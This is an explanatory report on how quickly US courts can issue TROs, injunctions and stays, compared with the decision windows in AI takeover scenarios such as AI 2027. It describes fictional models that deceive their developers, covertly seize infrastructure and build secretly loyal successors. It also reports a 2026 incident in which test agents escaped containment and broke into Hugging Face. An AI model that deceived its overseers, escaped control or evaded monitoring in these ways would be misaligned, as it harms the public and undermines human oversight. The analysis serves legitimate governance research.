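# How fast US courts can issue emergency orders, compared with the time AI takeover scenarios allow

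## What emergency court orders are and why their speed matters for AI

A judge issues an emergency court order early in a lawsuit, before the court has decided who is right, to prevent harm that a later judgment could not undo. In the United States, such an order can bar a company from publishing a trade secret, make a government agency keep an official in office, or suspend another court's ruling. Judges can issue the fastest of these orders within hours. All of them expire after a set time or are replaced by a later ruling, and the losing side often tries to get them lifted sooner.

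These orders matter for AI because some choices about AI systems may be irreversible. A frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models) or a government might give a model control of the computers it runs on, or keep using a model after tests have shown that it deceives its makers. Speed matters because a US court might have only days to act before such a choice is made.

People have begun to take AI disputes of this size to court. In November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a state court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Labs can also seek court orders. A federal court in California granted Anthropic an interim order in its dispute with the Department of Defense (Institute for Law & AI, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*).

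In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered an essay that raised the concern, among others, that governments will have too little time to grapple with AI policy. The essay called for spreading the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) over many years instead of one. Courts seem like a partial answer if that slowdown never comes, because judges can apply existing law without waiting for Congress to pass a new one, though only when someone brings a lawsuit.

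### How a case reaches a judge

A civil case is a non-criminal legal dispute between two or more parties. According to the federal judiciary's guide *Civil Cases*, it begins when one side, the plaintiff, files a document called a complaint and delivers a copy to the other side, the defendant. In the complaint, the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has the power to hear the dispute, and asks for a remedy. The remedy can be money or, more relevant here, an order that the defendant stop doing something.

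The plaintiff can be a person, business, organization or government body, so a state attorney general, a rival company or a nonprofit could try to sue a lab. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, meaning that they have suffered or face a concrete injury that the court can remedy.

An ordinary case moves slowly after the complaint. The two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. They argue over what evidence can be used, and judges encourage them to settle. If they don't, the case goes to trial. Emergency orders exist because harm can happen well before the case ends.

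A US court can issue an emergency order only after somebody files a case, because judges have no power to open one on their own. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith*, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier judge's remark that courts "do not, or should not, sally forth each day looking for wrongs to right." Justia's *Judicial Power and Jurisdiction Cases and Controversies*, a commentary on the Constitution, traces this principle to Chief Justice Marshall, who held that judicial power can act only when a party asserts its rights in the form that the law prescribes. For a dangerous AI system, the time needed to get an order therefore depends on more than the judge's speed. Someone outside the lab, or someone inside who is willing to go against it, must first learn of the danger, find a lawyer and put the facts on paper.

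The plaintiff also has to pick a court. The federal system has three levels, which U.S. Courts describes in *Court Role and Structure*:

- The 94 district courts are the trial courts. A district judge hears the evidence, determines the facts and applies the law to them. Nearly every federal request for an emergency order starts here.
- The 13 courts of appeals review what happened below. Their judges ask whether the trial court applied the law correctly, and they do not hold a new trial.
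- The Supreme Court sits at the top and mostly chooses which cases it will take.

Each state also has its own courts, usually with a similar hierarchy from trial court to state supreme court, and with their own versions of the emergency orders below. Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of civil case, chiefly those that involve the Constitution, a federal law or the US government, and disputes between residents of different states over a large enough sum. A claim under California's consumer law against a California company may well belong in a California court. The US Supreme Court hears appeals from state supreme courts as well as from the federal courts of appeals, as the Sixth Circuit explains in *Structure of the Federal Judiciary*. In state cases, it reviews questions of federal law.

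Trial courts are the lowest of several levels, so a defendant can ask higher courts to lift a trial judge's emergency order. A plaintiff who was denied an order can ask the same courts to issue one.

### The orders a judge can give before the case ends

Courts normally decide on a remedy at the end of a case, after hearing both sides. They can act earlier to prevent irreparable harm, which is harm that neither money nor a later judgment could repair. In *Temporary Blocks* (2025), the law professor Suzanne Goldberg gives the example of a neighbor who plans to chop down a rare old tree on your land. You might win damages two years later, but you would not get the tree back.

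An AI takeover would be about as irreparable as harm can be, but a plaintiff seeking an injunction must also persuade the judge that the harm is likely and meet the other parts of the legal test.

The first order is usually a temporary restraining order (TRO), which freezes the situation until the court can hold a proper hearing. The judge typically decides from the plaintiff's filings and can do so ex parte, which means without hearing from the other side. *Temporary Restraining Order*, from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, explains that a TRO differs from an injunction because a judge may grant it immediately, with no notice to the opponent and no hearing. A TRO usually lasts about two weeks. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies*, caps a TRO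 issued without notice at 14 days. The judge can extend it once for a similar period if there is good reason, and for longer if the restrained side agrees.

A preliminary injunction binds a party until the court decides the case. The judge can issue one only after the defendant has had notice and a chance to argue, and the hearing can resemble a small trial with evidence from both sides. Plaintiffs often ask for a TRO and a preliminary injunction at once, so that the TRO keeps things as they are while the judge considers the injunction. If the harm is further off, the plaintiff may skip the TRO. A preliminary injunction usually lasts for months and sometimes for years, as Goldberg notes. The losing side can appeal it immediately, whereas appeals of TROs are less common and most other appeals have to wait until the case is over.

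An appeal does not by itself suspend an injunction. The losing party must ask for a stay, which is an order that suspends another court's order or a government action while a challenge proceeds. Newcomers easily misread the term, because a stay can either prevent or permit a dangerous deployment, depending on which command it suspends. If a district judge forbids a lab to deploy a model and a court of appeals stays that injunction, the lab is free to deploy. But if the government has ordered the lab to deploy the model, a stay of that order keeps the model switched off.

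A stay usually lasts as long as the appeal, which means months or more. According to the Supreme Court's *A Reporter's Guide to Applications*, a stay from that court normally lasts until the justices decide whether to hear the case and, if they take it, until they rule. An administrative stay should last only days, to give judges time to read the papers before they decide whether to grant a regular stay. *Supreme Court Emergency Orders and Trump 2.0*, in the newsletter Executive Functions, reports complaints that some appeals courts have let administrative stays run for a very long time.

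All of these are interim orders. A merits ruling decides who is legally right, after full argument and, in a trial court, after the evidence is in. If the plaintiff wins, the judge can make the ban permanent. A merits ruling lasts indefinitely unless a higher court overturns it, but Executive Functions says a final answer on a challenge to a presidential action takes years, counting the time in the trial court, the court of appeals and the Supreme Court.

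The Supreme Court handles requests for interim orders on its emergency docket, also called the interim or shadow docket. The justices decide these requests quickly, mostly on short written briefs and without oral argument. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026) that an interim order is meant to hold things in place until the court can consider the case fully, but that the event at issue, such as an election or an execution, sometimes happens first. The interim order is then the last ruling with any practical effect. The same would probably happen in a dispute over an irreversible AI decision, and the judge who granted or refused the first orders would in effect decide the case on a thin record.

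### What an AI takeover scenario is

Whether a court is fast enough depends on how quickly an AI takeover would happen. Nobody has observed one, so the available timelines come from scenarios. An AI takeover scenario is a dated story or forecast in which AI systems, or people using them, gain control that others cannot reverse.

The best-known AI takeover scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started over many times until they had a story they found plausible. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses its AI models to speed up its own AI research. In the first ending they wrote, the race for more powerful AI continues. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

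In the hopeful branch of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and shuts it down. Emergency court orders matter for AI because of choices like this, in which identifiable people at one company know something alarming, can still act, and will greatly affect the outcome by what they do next. In the group's 2026 variation, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it. With several companies, a court order against one of them may not be enough.

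In other scenarios, a judge would have less to act on. In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), a model called U3 develops its own goals while appearing cooperative, and covertly gains control of its creators' infrastructure. Early on, the company's staff worry about the model but ignore their concerns because of competition, so a plaintiff might have had something to allege in a complaint at that stage. Once the model is acting in secret, there may be no visible event to sue over. A court order also binds people and organizations that know of it, not software, so it works only if the people who receive it can still switch the software off.

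These stories are speculative, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of their own work guesswork, though they based it on background research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted a scenario they believed was realistic and that would also reach a wide audience, since a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument. The second aim is a reason for some caution, because a gripping story may favor fast, dramatic events over slow, muddled ones. For the comparison with courts, the intervals between events matter more than the calendar dates. A scenario can be wrong about the year and still be informative about whether people would have three days or three months to change course.

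### The two times to compare

The decision window is the time between the moment a pivotal choice about an AI system opens and the moment it can no longer be reversed. The court response time runs from the dangerous event to actual compliance with a court order. It has four parts:

court response time = time to find out + time to file + time to rule + time to comply

"Finding out" here means that someone able to sue learns of the danger, which is different from the exchange of evidence that lawyers call discovery. News reports about emergency orders tend to include only the time the court took to rule, often counted from the filing, which makes courts look faster than they would be in an AI emergency.

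In an invented example, a lab learns from tests on a Monday that its newest model has been deceiving the staff. The managers still decide to give the model control of the company's data centers the following Monday, after which nobody could reliably turn it off. The decision window is seven days. An employee alerts a state attorney general on Wednesday, the state's lawyers file on Friday, a judge signs a TRO on Saturday, and the engineers cancel the handover on Sunday. The court response time is six days, which leaves one day to spare. If the employee hesitates until Friday and the other steps take as long as before, the engineers don't receive and act on the order until Tuesday, a day too late, even though the judge still rules within a day of the filing.

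The court response time and the decision window start with the same event here, so the order is in time if the response time is shorter than the window. An earlier warning would let the plaintiff start sooner, provided it was concrete enough for a court to accept the case.

An order that arrives in time may still not be enough. The TRO in the example runs out after about two weeks, and the managers may want to go ahead as much as before. Unless the lab changes its mind or the model is made safe in the meantime, the state needs an extension and then a preliminary injunction, which it has to defend against requests for a stay. The court therefore has to get a first order obeyed in time and then keep an order in force for as long as the dangerous choice remains open.

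## How much time AI takeover scenarios leave for the decisive choices

Kokotajlo and colleagues date nearly every event in *AI 2027* to a month, which makes it the best scenario for measuring how long people would have to act. In the scenario, people have about two to four months between the first good evidence that a model is working against its makers and the point where they can no longer stop it. The public knows about the danger for only the last one to three of those months.

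These lengths are ranges because the events are dated only by month. An event in September and another in December could be anywhere from 62 to 121 days apart.

### From the first evidence to the vote

The crisis begins after OpenBrain, the fictional company, builds Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human. Kokotajlo and colleagues tell it in this order:

- **September 2027.** Test results suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company. OpenBrain's alignment researchers, whose job is to make models pursue the goals people intended, circulate a memo. In a series of tense meetings, the safety team asks management to stop using Agent-4 until they understand what is going on. Management is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.
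- **October 2027.** A whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. Congress sends out subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask this committee to end all internal use of Agent-4, and it votes 6–4.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the six votes are for continuing, and in the other they are for slowing down, so two people changing their minds would change the ending. In a group that closely divided, a pending lawsuit might matter even before a judge ruled on it, for example by giving a hesitant official a reason to wait.

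Before the leak, very few people could have objected. AI 2027 limits knowledge of the full abilities of Agent-2, an earlier model, to 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials in January 2027. Only ten of the staff are alignment researchers. The public first hears of Agent-4 from the newspaper.

The public then has less than a month to influence the vote, and probably much less. In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain spends October training a safer replacement after the vote, so the vote must come within a week or two of the leak. The committee could still reverse its decision later, so the window stays open beyond October.

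### If the committee keeps Agent-4 running

In the ending where the race continues, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. By November, Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. After some debate, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally, then gives it more autonomy in areas including lobbying and military work. By December, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult it directly, and most people with access use it for hours every day. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December 2027 "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. People could probably still have switched Agent-5 off that month if they had tried.

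The first harm that everyone would recognize comes about two and a half years after humans lose control. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, the US and China sign a treaty that their AIs have secretly rigged in 2029, and the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Before then, the economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, and the people who predicted disaster are mocked.

This gap would make it very hard for a plaintiff to get an order in December 2027. They would have to show a judge that irreparable harm was likely, at a time AI 2027 describes as one of incredible optimism. Their best evidence would be the leaked memo, which OpenBrain's own managers had found inconclusive.

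### If the committee slows down

In this ending of Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-4 keeps running at first after the vote to slow down. OpenBrain restricts communication between copies of the model, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions older versions of it in isolation. Within a few weeks, the researchers find enough evidence to persuade the leadership to shut Agent-4 down. People needed a short period in which the model had less freedom and more experts were examining it, and a TRO could in principle provide something similar.

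More choices follow, though. In November 2027, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing US companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The Act lets the government direct private industry for national defense. The company leaders and officials who now share control of OpenBrain become aware of how much power they hold, and a few fantasize about taking over the world. The authors think the struggle over who controls the AIs would most likely be settled during 2028.

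OpenBrain must also decide whether to let a model called Safer-3 design its successor. In February 2028, tests find that Safer-3 could plan the destruction of the biosphere. The researchers consider it safe enough for the task, and by April the successor, Safer-4, is far smarter than any human. Some people ask for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. In March, the Vice President is still campaigning on having prevented OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence, and the President doesn't announce superhuman AI until May. So even in the hopeful ending, the time for a decisive choice passes before the public knows about it.

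The table lists the windows from both endings. The opening and closing dates come from Kokotajlo and colleagues, and the lengths are inferred from those dates.

| Choice | Who decides | Who else knows | Opens (stated) | Closes (stated) | Length (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep using Agent-4 | OpenBrain's managers, then the Oversight Committee | Some officials; the public from October | September 2027: internal memo | December 2027: last plausible month of human control | 2–4 months |
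| The same choice, counted from the leak | Oversight Committee | The public | October 2027: newspaper story | December 2027 | 1–3 months |
| The committee's first vote on Agent-4 | Oversight Committee | The public | October 2027: newspaper story | October 2027: vote | Under 1 month, probably 1–2 weeks |
| Whether to give Agent-5 more autonomy (race ending) | OpenBrain and the Oversight Committee | Senior officials | November 2027: internal use begins | December 2027 | Up to 2 months |
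| Whether to let Safer-3 design a superintelligence (slowdown ending) | OpenBrain | The President; the public only in May | February 2028: tests of Safer-3 | April 2028: Safer-4 exists | 1–3 months |
| Who will control the AIs (slowdown ending) | Company leaders and officials, including the President | Few, if any | November 2027: new leadership structure | During 2028 | 1–14 months |

The month labels may not be exact. In the November chapter of the race ending, the authors write that the committee decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, although it voted in October.

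The table omits two shorter intervals because they aren't decision windows in the sense used here. In July 2027, OpenBrain gives outside evaluators a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, one week before releasing it to the public. Early results suggest it is extremely dangerous, but the company releases it anyway. That choice is reversible because the model stays on OpenBrain's servers. The other interval is the active phase of China's theft of Agent-2, which takes less than two hours. The theft is irreversible, but Chinese intelligence would ignore a US judge's order.

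### Scenarios without a calendar

People could also carry out a takeover. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. Such people might replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them, or build secret loyalties into AI systems that are hard to detect.

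The decisive choice in such a coup might be a private instruction. In an appendix on power grabs, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a company whose rules tell its AIs to follow the CEO's orders. The CEO could order them to make the next generation secretly obedient to the CEO. According to the appendix, this would probably not even be illegal. A plaintiff who somehow found out in time might then have no law to sue under. In another example, a president openly claims the right to command the AIs. Courts would be better placed to respond to that, because there would be a public act to challenge from the first day.

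Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells a takeover story in which the decision windows could be even shorter than in *AI 2027*. In the story, a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they deliberately made the story "especially slow and comprehensible". They could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and they consider it entirely plausible that Sable would then have easily reached superintelligence. In that case, the decision window would be the time between someone at Galvanic proposing the instruction and someone giving it, which could be an afternoon. Nobody outside the company would need to know.

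According to the questions and answers on the If Anyone Builds It site, the authors made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, but not careful enough, partly because they think that is realistic. An outsider who looked at such a company might see safety procedures and little to complain about in court.

An outsider would have the same difficulty in Clymer's scenario, where the staff's early worries stay inside the company.

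### Courts in the scenarios

In the main narrative of *AI 2027*, nobody sues OpenBrain, no court issues an injunction, and no state attorney general gets involved, even after a leak leads to a front-page story about an out-of-control AI. This seems unrealistic, because advocacy groups were already suing AI companies in 2026 and such a story would probably bring several lawsuits within days.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why they expect so little from judges. In their scenario, when OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February 2027, it wants good relations with the executive branch, the only actor that can still stop it. They say in a note that Congress and the courts can't because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and "too out of the loop." The note gives no figures for how long real cases take. Being out of the loop is also a separate problem that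 faster judges wouldn't solve.

Fast courts would not always make these scenarios safer, because litigation can also obstruct the government. In August 2027, the White House considers taking the data centers of trailing companies, which AI 2027 says would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the CEOs resisted. When the President does something similar in the hopeful ending, it works partly because the CEOs agree not to sue. If one of them had won a TRO, it would have delayed a step that OpenBrain needed for its slowdown.

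Courts influence only one decision, and they do so without hearing a case. In March 2028, the Oversight Committee has to decide how much Safer-3 may help election campaigns. The members expect that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if the committee chose the winner, so they give both major parties equal access.

### Why the windows are so short

The main reason is the speed of AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure it with a progress multiplier, which compares the pace of algorithmic progress (better training methods, as opposed to more chips) with what humans would achieve without AI. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 in March 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. At 50, OpenBrain makes about a year of ordinary progress every week, or about two years in the time managers would spend if they took two weeks to think about the memo.

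The scenario's milestones get closer together for the same reason. In the race ending, AI matches the best human coders in March 2027 and surpasses the best human AI researchers at every research task by August. By November it is vastly better at research than any human, and by December it is much better at every cognitive task. The gaps are five months, three months and one month. For each gap, the authors guessed how long humans alone would take, then shortened that time according to how much they expected the AIs to help.

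Fast research also makes the evidence harder to check. In the scenario, humans already need several days in April 2027 to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day, and by autumn they can barely follow the work. An expert witness would have the same difficulty following the work and less access to it.

Secrecy shortens only the part of the window that outsiders can use. After China steals Agent-2, the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or fires people who sympathize with AI safety, for fear they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI Security Institute learns nothing because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only models the company releases externally. These measures remove many of the people who might have alerted a court.

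Rivalry makes the people in charge reluctant to use the time they have. OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent in September, so a pause of more than two months would give up the lead. OpenBrain does lose its lead in the hopeful ending, where the two companies are level by December, and it recovers only because the government has given it far more computing power. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 variation, OpenBrain's rivals are only a month behind, so it could pause for even less time before losing its lead.

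### Whether such short windows are realistic

Much of the disagreement concerns how far AI can speed up research. Skeptics can point out that experiments need chips and take time to run, however quickly an AI thinks. Kokotajlo and colleagues account for this in their estimates. In March 2027 of their scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its research goes only 4 times faster. They also accept that progress would run into limits. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, AIs that speed up research 100 times would hit them after about 18 to 37 days. This isn't very reassuring, since a few weeks of such progress could be enough to produce a system that people can't control. The discount for experiments is also a guess, and if the true slowdown is much larger, decision windows would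 be longer.

*AI 2027* estimates that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in its story. If the window for stopping Agent-4 changed in proportion, it would last between 12 days and 20 months. Political decisions wouldn't speed up or slow down in proportion, because a committee needs time to meet however fast the research goes. Still, the range is a reason to be cautious about concluding from *AI 2027* that courts would or wouldn't have time.

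Critics can also note that Kokotajlo and colleagues have moved their dates, but these revisions have little to do with decision windows, which depend on how fast things go after AI has automated most research. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. In notes added to the website in 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved the median for a superhuman coder another year and a half later.

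A more basic objection is that a long chain of specific events is unlikely to happen exactly as written. Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but said that working through a specific story is valuable even when the story is improbable. To check its story, the team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from more than 100 people. The exercises are some of the better evidence here because players have to make decisions under time pressure, but they can't show how a real president or board would behave. In an earlier scenario, from 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chip export controls and training runs that cost $100 million. But success in predicting technical and policy trends over several years is weak evidence that a scenario can predict what ten people would do in a given October.

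The handover of power may be the weakest part of the race ending. Within about two months of a front-page scandal, the government trusts the same company's next model with military work. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. It is hard to believe that a lobbyist's skill could win over the government that quickly, when Congress has just issued subpoenas and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority. Fear of China could explain some of the government's haste. If officials handed over authority more slowly, a court would have more time to act.

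Other assumptions in *AI 2027* are also favorable to courts. The memo, leak and vote happen only because OpenBrain's tests catch Agent-4, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that the tests would miss it. In that case, the choice to rely on the model would look like an ordinary business decision to everyone involved, and the time for a court to act would pass without anyone realizing it.

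The slowest scenarios have no clear window for the decisive choices. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose control of the economy, the state and other important systems through existing trends and incentives alone, without a sudden leap in AI abilities or an openly hostile AI. If this takes years, as seems likely, courts would have plenty of time to rule. But a plaintiff would struggle to name one decision for a judge to forbid, since each step might be legal and even popular. Courts are also part of the state, so their ability to act for people could weaken over the same period.

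*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques scenarios of this kind, points out that they share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If disruption from AI led to abrupt crises instead, there might again be particular events and decisions that someone could take to court.

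## What must happen before anyone can ask a court to act

Before anyone can file a case, someone has to notice the danger, and someone outside the lab has to hear about it. A person or public body with the right to sue has to come forward, find a law the lab is breaking or about to break, and gather sworn evidence. Two incidents from 2026 show how long the first two steps can take.

### Noticing the danger

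In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a closed test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed that November, four nonprofits say that OpenAI didn't discover the incident until days later.

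The agents had been misbehaving for much longer than that. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, Willison (2026) worked out the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The agents first reached the internet, indirectly, on May 26. On July 4 their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used. By July 8 they had found another way to communicate.

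On July 16, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was affected too. OpenAI identified the attack on its own systems on July 19. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. OpenAI then realized that the attackers were its own agents.

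| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' first indirect internet access to OpenAI identifying the attack | May 26 to July 19 | 54 days |
| Outage caused by the agents to OpenAI identifying the attack | July 4 to July 19 | 15 days |
| Hugging Face's announcement to OpenAI realizing its agents were responsible | July 16 to July 20 | 4 days |

By contrast, once the agents had a foothold at Hugging Face, they needed less than 13 hours to take control of several of its computer clusters.

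OpenAI's staff had some of the evidence early on. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had switched off certain safeguards for the tests so the results would show what the models could do, and that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. This is worrying because the decisive choices in takeover scenarios mostly concern models a lab is still using internally. OpenAI plans to monitor its research systems more, so it may notice the next incident sooner.

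The July incident was probably easy to detect. The agents were trying to pass their tests, they caused an outage, and the victim went public. A model like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which deliberately works against its makers, would have reason to avoid all of that.

### Telling someone outside the lab

Hugging Face had the clearest injury of anyone and knew about the break-in before OpenAI did, but for at least four days it had nobody to sue because it didn't know whose agents were responsible. The public learned of OpenAI's role quickly, by July 22.

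The other incident took far longer to come out. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was two to four months, depending on the exact dates, and OpenAI may not have known either for part of that time. Still, in *AI 2027*, humans also lose control two to four months after the first good evidence against Agent-4.

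Two states have passed laws that set reporting deadlines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours.

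The public cannread these reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. The office may share a report with other state agencies, but it doesn't have to. So a nonprofit that wanted to sue would learn nothing from the report itself, and the attorney general might not see it.

SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require harm to have already happened, such as injury or death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fit the fourth category,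 which is debatable. If it did, the report would have been due on August 3, 15 days after July 19 and some ten weeks after the agents first reached the internet.

The memo about Agent-4 in *AI 2027* seems closer to what the fourth category is for. But managers who found the evidence circumstantial, as OpenBrain's did, could say they hadn't discovered an incident yet.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Large developers will then have 72 hours to report an incident to the state after determining that one has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish an annual report. The deadlines in both states depend on what the company knows, so they don't cover the weeks before anyone there notices the incident.

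Voluntary commitments add little basis for asking a court to act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026 that calls on companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks during training. It has no mandatory timeline or penalty, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

Word of a danger would probably get out of a lab fastest through an employee. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, among others. A worried researcher could call the attorney general's office on the day the memo circulates. The whistleblower in *AI 2027* goes to a newspaper instead, and not until the following month.

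### Who is allowed to sue over a harm that hasn't happened

An outsider who finds out in time still needs standing to sue in federal court, and standing is hard to show when the injury has not happened yet.

The leading case is *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, which the Supreme Court decided five to four in 2013. A group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They often talked to likely targets of this surveillance, so they argued there was a reasonable likelihood that the government would intercept their conversations too. The appeals court thought this was enough for them to sue.

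The Supreme Court disagreed. A future injury, the majority held, has to be "certainly impending." The plaintiffs' fear depended on a chain of five events:

1. The government would decide to target the people they talked to.
2. It would use this particular law and not some other power.
3. The special surveillance court would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. The plaintiffs would be on the line at the time.

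The majority called the chain speculative, partly because it depended on what independent people would decide.

The plaintiffs also argued that they had already suffered a real loss, because they had spent money to protect themselves, for instance by flying abroad to talk to people in person. The majority answered that people cannot create standing by spending money to guard against a harm that is not certainly impending.

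An AI takeover claim would depend on a similar chain of five steps: the lab builds the next model, the model has harmful goals, the tests miss them or the managers ignore the results, the lab gives the model enough power, and nobody can switch it off afterwards. If a plaintiff persuaded a judge that each step was 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Most people would find a 17 percent chance of catastrophe intolerable, but it is far from "certainly impending."

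A plaintiff has some room to argue that a risk of future harm is enough for standing. In a footnote, the *Clapper* majority accepted that the Court had sometimes found standing on a "substantial risk" of harm, and the Court repeated that phrase in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). It hasn't explained whether a smaller chance of a much worse harm counts as substantial. In 2006, before *Clapper*, the federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council sue over an ozone-depleting chemical although the risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 per person. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could expect to get the disease. That reasoning is hard to apply to AI takeover, which would harm either almost everyone or nobody, and for which there are no case counts from which to estimate the risk.

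The plaintiffs in *Clapper* also couldn't prove that the government was listening to them, because the program was classified. A little over three months after they lost, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed much more about how the government was using the law. Someone suing a lab over a model that only a few hundred people know about would have the same problem of proof.

Past harm alone doesn't give someone standing to seek an order against future harm. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom the police had choked during a traffic stop asked for an order against chokeholds. The Supreme Court held that he could sue for damages but lacked standing for the order, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. By the same logic, Hugging Face could probably sue OpenAI for damages over the break-in, but to get an order about OpenAI's future models, it would have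 to show that OpenAI's agents were likely to attack it again.

Lawyers therefore doubt that anyone can sue before disaster strikes. In the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, attorneys answer "Not So Fast."

Plaintiffs can avoid some of these limits in state court, because the constitutional limits in *Clapper* apply only to federal courts. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Since a 2004 ballot measure, a private plaintiff can sue under it only after losing money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court decided that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time and other resources to respond to a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it wasn't just preparing to sue. A kind of spending that didn't establish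 standing in *Clapper* can therefore be enough in a California court. A defendant can try to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge who found no standing there would have to send it back.

### Why attorneys general face fewer obstacles

A state attorney general can skip most of that argument. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general sue on behalf of the public without having lost anything, and many other states' consumer laws work similarly. Attorneys general can also demand documents and testimony before filing a case, whereas a private group normally has to sue first and ask for documents later. Under SB 53, a lab's employees can safely report to the attorney general, among other officials.

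Several have already used these powers against OpenAI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes two sets of cases:

- Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI had misled people about how safe ChatGPT is. In September the state requested an order that would stop the company from building new models unless outsiders oversaw the work.
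- Eight other states sued in October in courts around the country. They want penalties, and an order against developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

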